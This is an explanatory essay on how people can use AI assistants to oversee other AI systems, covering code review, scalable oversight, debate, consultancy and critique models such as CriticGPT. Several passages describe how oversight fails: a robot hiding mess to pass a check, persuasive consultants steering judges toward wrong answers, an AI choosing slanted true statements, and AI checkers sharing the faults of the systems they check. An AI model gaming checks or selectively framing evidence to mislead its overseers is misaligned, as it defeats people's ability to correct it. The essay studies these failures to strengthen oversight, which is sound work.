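# Human-machine integration in oversight: using AI systems' own analysis to help people supervise them

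## What it means to supervise a machine with a machine's help

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system does and have the power to correct it, refuse its work or shut it down. To do this, they need to be able to tell good behaviour from bad, which becomes difficult when a system works faster than people can read or does work that few people understand. One response is to have an AI help the supervisor by gathering evidence, pointing out faults or searching records, while a person makes the judgement.

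People often use "oversight" and "control" to mean the same thing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes separating them and using "supervision" for both together. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, as a sandbox or a programmed altitude limit on an autopilot does. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of management and policy, and it finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones.

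Oversight and control can overlap. Manheim and Homewood also allow for "active" oversight, where a person watches a running system and intervenes, and the intervention is itself control. They give the example of an automated factory line with a human inspector who rejects bad products. The inspector oversees the system if its boundary is drawn around the machines alone, but is one of its controls if the boundary includes the inspector. They leave that choice to management, though they think it has practical consequences. Either way, the inspector is no use without the ability to detect failures, which they call the sine qua non of all oversight.

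Much AI oversight resembles the inspector's job. The overseer is the person or group who must judge a system's behaviour and can act on that judgement. The overseen system is the AI whose outputs or actions the overseer judges. An assistant is an AI that helps the overseer judge.

### A 3,000-line code change

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands on its own, has written a 3,000-line change to a company's payment software. It submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that someone else can inspect before the change joins the shared code. The reviewer who has to decide whether to accept it is the overseer, and the agent is the overseen system.

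By late 2026, keeping up with the output of AI agents is an everyday problem. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but agents now write it faster than seniors can read it. Lamb (2026) describes the effect on the open-source project Apache DataFusion in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*. The project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours.

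In unaided oversight, the reviewer reads the 3,000 lines, runs the tests and decides. Compilers and test suites are machines too, but they run fixed checks and leave the analysis to the reviewer. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Manheim and Homewood call real-time oversight of such changes "not meaningful", because even the people who develop a complex system often do not understand what a change to it will do. That reason has little to do with time, so it also counts against review before acceptance, where the reviewer has hours rather than the seconds a live monitor might have.

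In assisted oversight, an AI supplies analysis and a person makes the judgement. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes one such product. Several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, rank the remaining bugs by severity and post them as comments. Approval is "still a human call". On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews find something, with 7.5 issues on average, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many bugs the agents missed. One of Anthropic's cases does show how the agents can help. A one-line change to a live service looked routine, but the agents flagged that it would break the service's login system. The fault was obvious once pointed out, but the engineer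 said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone.

In delegated oversight, the AI makes the judgement, and people at most set its rules or check samples. A single setting can turn assisted oversight into delegated oversight. According to Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI's findings do not by themselves approve or block a change, and a designated owner of the code must still approve it, but an engineer can choose to have the count of severe findings block a merge automatically. With that setting on, the team has delegated the decision to reject a change, while a person still decides whether to accept it. In the survey that Kerner reports, which an AI code-review vendor sponsored, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Oversight in those organisations could be assisted or delegated, depending on whether a person makes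 the decision after the AI's review.

The assistant can be the same agent that wrote the payment change, asked in the same session to list the change's weak points. It can also be a fresh copy of the same model with no record of having written the code, a different model, or a narrow tool that looks for one class of security flaw. All of these count as assisted oversight as long as a person makes the decision. They are not equally good choices, because a model that misread the task when writing the code may misread it again when reviewing.

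### Whether a person is still supervising

A dashboard with a warning light that comes on when a change looks risky is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly alerts as passive oversight because nobody watches continuously, but an alert calls in a person who can intervene. A person is supervising the changes that trigger the light, provided the reviewer can check why it came on and disagree. Nobody judges the other changes, which whoever set the threshold has delegated to the machine. A speedometer, by contrast, shows only the car's speed and leaves the driver to decide whether it is too fast.

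Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, analysed the detector and the person who responds to its alarms as two decision makers in series. On this analysis, the person does best to treat an alarm as evidence or testimony and weigh it against their own reading of the data. But an alarm biased for or against particular events quickly loses its value, however sensitive the detector is.

If an agent grades its own code change nine out of ten, and the change is merged automatically because nine meets the threshold, no person has supervised it. Manheim and Homewood treat a reasoning model that screens its own draft answers as a single system with a control inside it, and self-grading before a merge is similar. If a person set the threshold and checks a sample of the results, this is delegated oversight. If the grade goes to a reviewer who can read the code and overrule the grade, it is assisted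 oversight, though the help is somewhat compromised because the agent is judging its own work.

A reviewer who reads an AI's summary instead of the code and then clicks approve is formally doing assisted oversight, because a person has made the decision and carries the responsibility. But if the summary omits a flaw in the code, the reviewer will approve the change as if the flaw were absent.

How much the summary helps depends on the fault. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. An accurate summary may expose that better than the code does, because it states in plain words what the change is for. The summary is useless for catching a rounding error in the refund calculation unless the assistant noticed the error. So this reviewer is supervising the purpose of the change and has delegated the rest, perhaps without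 realising it. Linking each statement in the summary to the lines it describes would help, if the reviewer follows some of the links.

### Symbiosis, supervisory control and teams

The division of labour in assisted oversight goes back at least to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider expected people to set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Part of his evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experiments to a common measure, then a few seconds comparing them. He admitted this was a sample of one, but a code reviewer who spends an afternoon tracing function calls and a minute deciding would recognise the pattern. Licklider even imagined the computer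 "turning up flaws in the reasoning", though he meant the human's reasoning. He also granted that machines might in time outdo the brain at most things, and estimated that the period of symbiosis before then could last anywhere from ten to 500 years.

Thomas Sheridan studied supervisory control, in which a person occasionally gives a computer goals and receives reports while the computer runs the moment-to-moment loop of sensing and acting (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024, *Human control of AI systems*). The supervisor plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. Sheridan and Verplank also graded automation on a ten-step scale. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if a human approves, which is roughly how the coding agent and its reviewer work. At level 10, the computer does the whole job and decides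 whether to tell anyone.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods objected to improving person and machine separately, and from 1983 they wrote about joint cognitive systems. According to the summary in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (Naikar and colleagues, 2023), human and machine form a single unit, and what matters is what the unit achieves.

Woods's standard in 1985 was that a person and machine together should outperform either alone, which researchers now call complementarity. He doubted that one common design for expert systems could meet it. In that design, the machine collected data through the user, produced a solution, and left the user to accept or override it. The user carried the responsibility without much real authority. If wrongly overruling the machine would have too serious consequences, users might never overrule it, or they might find grounds to reject everything.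 Woods wanted machines to help people while they were reaching a decision. A code review bot that lists suspected bugs with line numbers is closer to what he wanted than one that posts "safe to merge" and leaves the user to accept or override that verdict.

Tsamados and colleagues extend the dispute to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and agents. They think supervisory control suits these systems badly because people who only watch lose track of the situation. The US Army, for example, found that operators of its Patriot air-defence missiles commonly lost awareness of the air tracks they were supposed to follow. People's skills also fade from disuse, and they come to trust a system too much after it has performed well for a long time.

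Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models make all of this worse. They process data at a speed and scale that people cannot follow, they vary so much from run to run that anomalies are hard to recognise, and they are poor at reporting when a task is beyond them. Supervision also provides only what the paper calls negative control, which means correcting something after it has gone wrong.

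They prefer human-machine teaming, in which the person and the AI redivide the work as circumstances change and the person contributes to the output throughout. They call this positive control. Such a team needs good communication and a shared picture of the task and of each member's limits. Its members must also be able to commit to a course of action, and they develop conventions by working together repeatedly.

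The evidence for teaming is limited, as Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge. A review they cite of 76 empirical studies found that the research had mostly taken place in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. Manheim and Homewood object, fairly, that the argument concerns control during operation and therefore has no implications for oversight. A reviewer who has spent the day writing the payment change with the agent is also poorly placed to judge it. Assisted oversight can borrow from teaming with fewer drawbacks if the reviewer teams up with the assistant and not the agent under review. When one model fills both roles, the reviewer will struggle to keep the two relationships separate.

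### Scalable oversight and human ratings

Machine-learning researchers came to the subject because people have too little time to fully evaluate a system's behavior throughout training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used the terms "scalable supervision" and "scalable oversight", with an office-cleaning robot as the example. The owner wants a room that would satisfy someone who inspected it for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours inspecting it after every training attempt. Training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that one by hiding the mess under a rug.

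Their remedies aim to get more from a small amount of careful feedback. The robot might learn from a few thorough inspections which easily observed signals predict an inspection's result, or request an inspection when it would be most informative. None of the proposals gives the human inspector an AI assistant. The term "scalable oversight" has since broadened. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two problems under it, the cost of frequent human evaluation and behaviour too complex for people to evaluate easily, such as intricate code. The term now mostly means research on supervising AI at tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight.

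Human judgement matters here partly because developers train models on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two answers. These people are called raters, as are AI systems that do the same job. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. A modest number of human judgements can therefore steer training on a vast number of outputs that no person sees. Developers also use ratings to test models, for instance to decide whether a new version is better than the old one.

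A rater's mistakes harm both training and testing. If raters favour code with tidy formatting and confident comments, and overlook a faulty refund calculation, the reward model will reproduce that preference and training will push the coding agent towards it. When the same raters test the new agent, they will score it higher than the old one.

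## The argument that people need the system's own analysis

The case for assisted oversight has five premises:

1. Oversight works only if the overseer can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in the time available.
2. For highly complex systems, an unaided person cannot do this.
3. AI systems have the analytic ability that the person lacks.
4. A person can borrow that ability and still judge what it produces.
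5. A person should remain the judge.

If all five premises hold, people need AI assistance to oversee highly complex systems. The assistance can come from a different AI than the one being overseen, because the third premise requires only that some AI has the missing ability. The overseen system, or a copy of it, is the only possible assistant if it is the most capable AI available and checking its work takes as much ability as doing it.

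The first premise is hard to deny, though a team can manage for a while without being able to tell good behaviour from bad. A sandbox or a cap on refunds limits the damage a coding agent can do even if nobody understands its code. But somebody has to choose the cap and notice when it is wrong, which requires that ability. The time available to notice a problem also varies a great deal. If a faulty calculation overpays some refunds, the company has a week to notice and correct it. If a change publishes customers' card numbers, noticing a minute after release is too late. Making actions reversible gives the overseer more time and requires no AI.

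### Length, volume and speed

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit evaluator METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long those who succeed take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent's own working time is typically several times shorter than the human time.

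The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is more than three working days for a skilled person who is new to the project. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The 27 hours would then become about 12 or about 62, and even 12 hours of work is more than a reviewer can retrace in an afternoon.

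These figures support the second premise only indirectly. METR can check the answers to the 27-hour tasks, so these are not the tasks an overseer would find hardest to judge. The figures do show how much work an agent can now give a reviewer at once. An agent fails about half the time on tasks of this length, and outside a test suite someone has to work out which attempts failed.

The volume of AI output is a separate problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), checking has become the bottleneck in mathematics because AI can generate papers much faster than people can referee them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) explains why better AI may not close the gap. Better generation lets one author produce many more plausible papers with almost no extra effort, while better checking still has to be applied to each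 paper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the share of work people can verify tends to zero, because the supply of AI labour can grow without bound and the supply of human oversight cannot. That result follows directly from the assumption about growth, and the paper does not establish how soon the share would become dangerously small.

Some systems also act too fast for people to check everything they do. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim, co-founder of an AI governance company, gives the example of a fraud model that evaluates millions of transactions an hour. If each check took a person ten seconds, checking one million transactions an hour would occupy about 2,800 people. An unaided person can still check a sample. If a reviewer examines 300 random transactions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But at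 a million transactions an hour, that could still mean nearly 10,000 mistakes an hour, and a small sample will usually miss a rare but serious fault.

Agents fall between the single long task and the fast stream of small decisions. Researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that agents' chains of actions are becoming too long for people to approve every step. They proposed that people instead decide at chosen points, depending on how risky and how reversible an action is, and listed AI-assisted review as one way to do this.

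### A throughput calculation for code review

The payment-software team can estimate how much of its problem is a shortage of reviewing hours. Suppose its agents submit ten changes a day of 3,000 lines each, and each reviewer has five hours a day for reading. Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines an hour, though real rates vary with the code and the reader. Suppose also that an assistant can pick out the 300 lines in each change that most need a person's attention, and that testing its findings takes the reviewer half an hour.

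| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines read per change | 3,000 | 300 |
| Hours per change | 10 | 1.5 |
| Hours per day for ten changes | 100 | 15 |
| Reviewers needed | 20 | 3 |

If reviewers read twice as fast, the team needs ten of them without assistance and two with it, so the assumed reading speed has little effect on the comparison. The difference depends heavily on leaving 2,700 lines of each change unread, and the reviewer will learn of a fault in those lines only if the assistant noticed it.

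The saving is also fixed at a factor of a little under seven, while the agents' output can keep growing. Fewer than three doublings of output would bring the team back to 100 hours of review a day. To keep up with further growth, the reviewers would have to read an even smaller share of the code.

The calculation shows only that unaided oversight is expensive, since a company with enough money could hire twenty reviewers. The second premise is a stronger claim, and it depends on how hard the code is to understand. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research that people carry out through AI agents, argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. The reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging whether it is correct. The paper doesn't measure this effort, but its argument suggests that 300 lines an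 hour may be too high an estimate for difficult code. Twenty reviewers who each understand a twentieth of the system may also miss a fault that arises from how two changes interact.

### Simpler systems, or none

A good objection to the second premise is that people choose how complex their systems are, and if they cannot judge a system, perhaps nobody should deploy it. The company could make the agent submit ten 300-line changes, each with a single purpose, instead of one 3,000-line change. It could use agents only for the parts of the software that its engineers already know well, or write the refund calculation by hand.

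Small changes help, and a team should probably ask for them whether or not it has an assistant. But the agents still produce 30,000 lines a day, and a fault that spans several small changes can be harder to see than one inside a single large change. Restricting what agents may do means the company gets less of the work it wanted from them, though for payment software that may be worthwhile.

A company can decline to deploy an agent, but it cannot stop other people from sending it their agents' output. Journals do not control how authors write their papers, and the volunteers who maintain Apache DataFusion did not choose their backlog of pull requests. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* adds that even if the best AI systems became highly reliable, paper mills and careless authors could keep using worse ones. Recipients could refuse everything that looks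 AI-generated, but they would lose good work and would still need a way to identify AI-generated work.

So the objection succeeds against anyone who treats complexity as a fact of nature. The second premise holds for systems that people have decided to use, or whose output they must deal with, even though they cannot judge the output without help.

### Where the missing ability could come from

The third premise has good support on code. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The support is weaker for work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring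 philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Even where an AI has the ability an overseer needs, something more dependable might also provide it. A formal proof is an argument written so precisely that a computer can check every step. The kernel of a proof checker is the small program that does this, accepting a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. As *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered", so it makes no difference whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from a model trying to deceive its users. The paper cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, as evidence that an AI can improve itself by training against such a checker.

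Suppose the payment team proves that no refund exceeds the original payment. The proof covers every possible order, which testing could not do, so the reviewer can stop worrying about that fault. But the proof would not reveal that refunds are going to the wrong customers unless someone had stated that property too. People still have to decide which properties matter and whether the formal statements mean what they intended. An AI can help translate ordinary requirements into formal ones, but it can also make translation errors, which the kernel cannot detect.

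Formal proof therefore reduces how much AI analysis an overseer needs. Where a team can write an adequate specification, it should rely on the proof checker and let an AI do the laborious work of writing the proof. The same goes for compilers, test suites and other simple tools. For much other work, such as a market analysis or an experimental plan, nobody knows how to write a specification that a computer could check, so an overseer who needs help has to get it from other people or from an AI.

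### Why checking can be easier than producing

The fourth premise seems paradoxical because it is unclear how a reviewer who cannot do the analysis could judge an assistant's version of it. The usual response is that checking an answer can take far less ability than finding it.

A person could find the factors of 10,403 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, until the twenty-sixth, 101, divides it evenly. Someone given the answer 101 × 103 can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how anyone found the factors or trusting whoever did. For much larger numbers, the search becomes enormous but the multiplication stays easy.

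*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives Sudoku and the Eight Queens puzzle as further examples. In the Eight Queens puzzle, eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Finding an arrangement takes a lot of trial and error, but checking one means looking at 28 pairs of queens. The paper also studied harder searches, such as identifying a video game from clues about its release year and series. Once a model has a candidate, it can check each clue with a simple web search. On most such tasks, models made fewer searches and other tool calls to check an answer than to find one, and the gap grew with difficulty.

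An assistant can use this asymmetry in code review by giving the reviewer something to test. A warning that the refund code "may have rounding problems" leaves the reviewer to do the analysis. A report that the refund on one particular order is a penny too high takes a minute to confirm, and confirming it proves that the code has a fault. The reviewer has no comparable test when the assistant reports no problems, because the code can handle any single order correctly and still have a fault.

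Mathematical arguments are a harder test, because checking them takes more than running an example. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models solve difficult open-ended problems and then check their own solutions step by step. According to human annotators, each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. That would help overseers who want to use a weaker assistant that they trust more.

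But the comparison is a weak test. If 70% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that approves every step will agree with the annotators 70% of the time and match the solver's score. A higher score shows that the model did better than that, but gives little information about how many of the wrong steps it caught. The models also checked the steps on their own, so the result does not show that a person could follow their reasons.

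### Work with no agreed test

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* holds that checking gets harder, relative to producing, as tasks become more complex. The study of deep search found the opposite. Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of work. The clues about a video game are separate from one another, however obscure the game is, so a checker can verify them one at a time. The parts of a program or an argument depend on one another, so a reviewer has to understand how they fit together.

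*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, says that overseeing AI takes less work than generating the answer only where there is a "bounded" check, one with a limited number of steps, such as a multiplication. It argues that the tasks AI is most useful for, including unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, lack such a check, so the overseer needs full competence in the subject. A student who can recite the definition of a limit but not use it may struggle to validate an AI's argument that depends on it. The paper also cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material correlated only weakly with how well they had.

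Research judgements are harder still to evaluate. If an assistant recommends that a laboratory abandon one line of research for another, the result may take years to arrive, and even then nobody will know what the abandoned line would have produced. Two experts can disagree about the recommendation without either being able to point to a mistake the other has made. The assistant can explain its reasons, but a person who could reliably judge them might well have been able to choose the research direction unaided.

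The assistant can still check the citations, the arithmetic and the claims about earlier experiments, and leave the person to weigh them. Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2024 result in which models that learned to convince a weaker verifier wrote reasoning that people also found easier to check. Neither approach supplies the missing test, and a reviewer who has confirmed ten facts may trust the recommendation more than those facts justify.

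The fourth premise is therefore true of only some work, and whether it is true has little to do with how impressive the work is. An overseer could confirm a counterexample to a famous conjecture in minutes but be unable to tell whether a two-page research plan is good.

### Letting an AI judge alone

If people struggle to keep up and AI can do the analysis, letting the AI make the judgement as well may seem natural. Kazim argues for something close to this. One AI would monitor another, independent AI and pass serious risks on to people. People would write the rules, set the thresholds and take responsibility for the outcomes, and the system would log every action so that someone could inspect and reverse it. Kazim has a commercial interest in this arrangement, but it is hard to see an alternative for a system that makes a million decisions an hour, other than slowing it down.

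For code review, a company might begin with a strict AI filter. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the aim of one such verifier, OSVerify, which judges mathematical solutions. It should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting valid ones no more often than a small tolerance, τ:

maximise Pr[reject | invalid], subject to Pr[reject | valid] ≤ τ.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 code changes are faulty, and that a filter rejects 80% of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones. It rejects 80 faulty and 45 sound changes. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are faulty, or about one in 44. The changes that reach reviewers are much better on average, but the reviewers have only an eighth less to read. The company would save much more of their time if they stopped reading the changes that pass, but it would then have delegated the decision to accept those changes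 to the filter.

People may still be better than AI at part of the job, which is one reason to keep a person as judge. For example, the reviewer may know that the company promised a large customer manual refunds until March, which appears nowhere in the code. METR's results on judgement-heavy tasks also support this reason. But it weakens as AI improves, and it may no longer apply to much of coding. Some experiments on people working with AI have found that a person who judges less well than the AI can make the final decision worse by overruling it.

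The reason from values is more durable. Suppose the company could stop some fraud by holding suspicious refunds for a week, but this would leave some honest customers short of money. An AI may predict both effects better than anyone in the company, but that doesn't entitle it to decide which matters more. People who answer to the customers should decide that. Kazim would agree, and would say they can do so by setting the rules. That is mostly right, but rules never anticipate everything, and whoever applies a rule to a case they did not foresee makes part of the choice for them.

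People also have reason to look at individual decisions because they may not be able to trust an assistant's report on them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how replacing human checks with cheap AI ones can create false confidence. A company can afford to have far more of its work checked by AI, so the share it records as verified holds steady. But if the AI that checks tends to fail in the same ways as the AI that did the work, the share that someone has really verified may be falling. A person can help because people tend to make different mistakes from an AI, but that benefit largely disappears if the person sees only the assistant's report.

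These reasons support a weaker version of the fifth premise, that people should set the standards, decide the cases the standards do not settle, and examine enough individual decisions themselves to find out whether the AI is applying the standards properly. They do not show that a person must judge every item. A person probably should still approve each change to the payment software, because a single change can expose every customer, but nobody can do the same for the fraud model.

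### Oversight methods as a licence for more complex systems

The researchers and officials who met in Singapore also warned that methods for overseeing highly capable systems may increase risk if developers use those methods to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. They worried that researchers may describe work on such methods as safety research even when it brings no net benefit to safety.

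The throughput calculation shows how this could happen without any bad intent. Assistance cuts the payment team's reviewing from 100 hours a day to 15, freeing 85 hours. The company could have its reviewers read more of each change, or it could run six times as many agents, which would use up almost all the freed time. If it runs more agents and then discovers that the assistant has been missing a class of fault, it will have six times as much suspect code and far too few people to read it. The team would have been safer with the original ten changes a day and no assistant, provided the company had paid for enough reviewers.

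Programmers faced a similar situation with compilers. Almost nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, and software has grown far beyond what anyone could check at that level. Few people think relying on compilers was a mistake. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and decades of use have exposed most of its serious faults. An AI assistant's reliability can differ from one kind of fault to the next, and may change when its developer releases a new version.

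The warning counts against treating the existence of an assistant as a reason to build the next, more complex system, but not against using an assistant to supervise a system that would exist anyway. Results from simpler systems may not carry over, so a developer who makes that argument needs evidence that the assistant still works on the new one. Without that evidence, the first premise fails again, and more is at stake.

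### Whether assistance is necessary or sufficient

The argument does not show that people strictly need the system's analysis, since they can refuse to deploy the system, make it simpler, prove the properties that matter, or delegate the judgement and accept the risk. They need its analysis only once they have rejected or run out of those options. If a company has decided to run agents whose work its engineers cannot review, has no adequate formal specification and wants a person to make the decision, it has no other way to give that person the analysis they lack. Many organisations are already in that position or close to it, often because of choices they could have made differently.

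Assistance is not sufficient either. The first three premises could be true of a system while the fourth is false, in which case the overseer would need help but have no way of judging it. Even if the fourth is true, the assistant may miss the fault, the reviewer may ignore a correct warning, or a manager may release the change anyway.

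## How an assistant helps someone judge a single piece of work

An assistant can help the reviewer of the 3,000-line payment change by answering questions about the code, finding the relevant parts of it, pointing out faults, dividing the review into smaller jobs, or arguing with another AI about whether the change is safe. Each form of help gives the reviewer something different to check.

### Open conversation

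The simplest form of help is a chat, in which the reviewer asks, for example, what happens if a customer cancels an order after a partial refund, and the assistant answers. To test the answer, the reviewer can ask again in a fresh session, rephrase the question, or compare the answer with something they already know about the software. These are mostly tests of consistency, since checking whether the answer is true would mean going back to the code.

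Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of help in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers pick a task that specialists can do but that neither the model nor unaided non-specialists can do reliably. The non-specialists work with the model and without help from the specialists, who only mark the results at the end. For the payment change, someone who had never worked on payments would review it with an assistant, and a senior payments engineer would then mark the verdict.

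Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need specialists. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story.

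| Share of correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts, no time limit | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, partly because the participants learned where the model was weak. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and found that it accepted their corrections even when they were wrong. They also asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat in between.

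The figures come from only four people per task, because the researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn which tactics worked. Real overseers rarely get that feedback. Participants' confidence on MMLU rose more than their accuracy, from 54% to 80%. When the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time.

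Models have since reached the expert estimate on MMLU, so the benchmark no longer suits this design. Later researchers have mostly used conversation as a baseline, in a harsher form called consultancy. The person questions an AI that has been assigned an answer to argue for, and that answer is correct half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate.

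Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested consultancy with people judging claims about COVID-19. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued for a wrong one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

A consultant that has to defend a random answer is an unfair stand-in for an assistant that is trying to be right. Still, the comparison shows that conversation helps only if the assistant is usually right about things the reviewer cannot check and its mistakes show up as inconsistencies under questioning. If the model misreads the refund code the same way every time, asking again in a fresh session will reassure the reviewer without exposing the mistake.

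### Finding evidence

The reviewer can instead ask the assistant to find material to read, such as the lines that calculate refunds, every place in the code that uses them, or the old ticket explaining why the company rounds down. The reviewer then draws their own conclusion from it. If the assistant misquotes a line, the reviewer will find out when they open the file.

Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants came up with this method themselves. They asked the model for a quotation from the story that contained the answer, then looked it up. Even a paraphrase helped if it mentioned something distinctive they could search for, such as a "radium gun". This method probably explains much of the gain on QuALITY, where participants could understand the story but didn't have time to read it.

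The evidence must be complete as well as genuine, and completeness is harder to check. The assistant might list fourteen places that call the refund function and leave out the fifteenth. An ordinary text search would probably find it, so the reviewer should run one. But no simple search will confirm that the assistant has found every company record relevant to the change.

Evidence can also be accurate and still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this in a simplified mathematical model of an exchange between AI systems and an overseer. Usually several sets of true statements would lead the overseer to the correct verdict, so an AI can choose among them for its own purposes. In the model, a small enough slant in each statement does not affect the verdict, but the extra information the slants convey can grow in proportion to the number of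 rounds.

An assistant could, for instance, use examples only from the best-tested part of the software to show that the refund calculation is correct. The reviewer would be right about the calculation but might overrate the rest of the software.

### Critique

A critique is a statement of a specific flaw. The assistant might report that line 1,412 rounds each item's refund before adding up the total, so the refund on an order of three items can be a penny off. The reviewer can check this by reading the line or running such an order. This works if the reviewer can recognise the flaw once the assistant has pointed it out.

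In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a model to summarise what a text says about a topic and to criticise such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

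People with help don't seem to have become less discerning. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from people with help valid, compared with 73% of those from people working alone. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that the researchers acknowledge is not very hard for people.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. The OpenAI researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, on human ratings of its critiques. Ratings are unreliable if the rater doesn't know what is wrong with the code, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then rated critiques of that code and could easily see which had caught the bug.

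CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On code where ChatGPT had made the errors itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug and the more likely it was to include an invented one. The researchers built a way to adjust this balance. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total of

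predicted human rating + *b* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *b* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a model, and the best choice probably depends on the work. A reviewer of payment software should tolerate more false alarms than the author of a script that will run once.

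Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and often deleted some, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

The code in these experiments was short and came without the rest of the project. McAleese and colleagues also point out that a real bug can span many lines and be hard to explain, a case they did not study.

### Review of every code change at OpenAI

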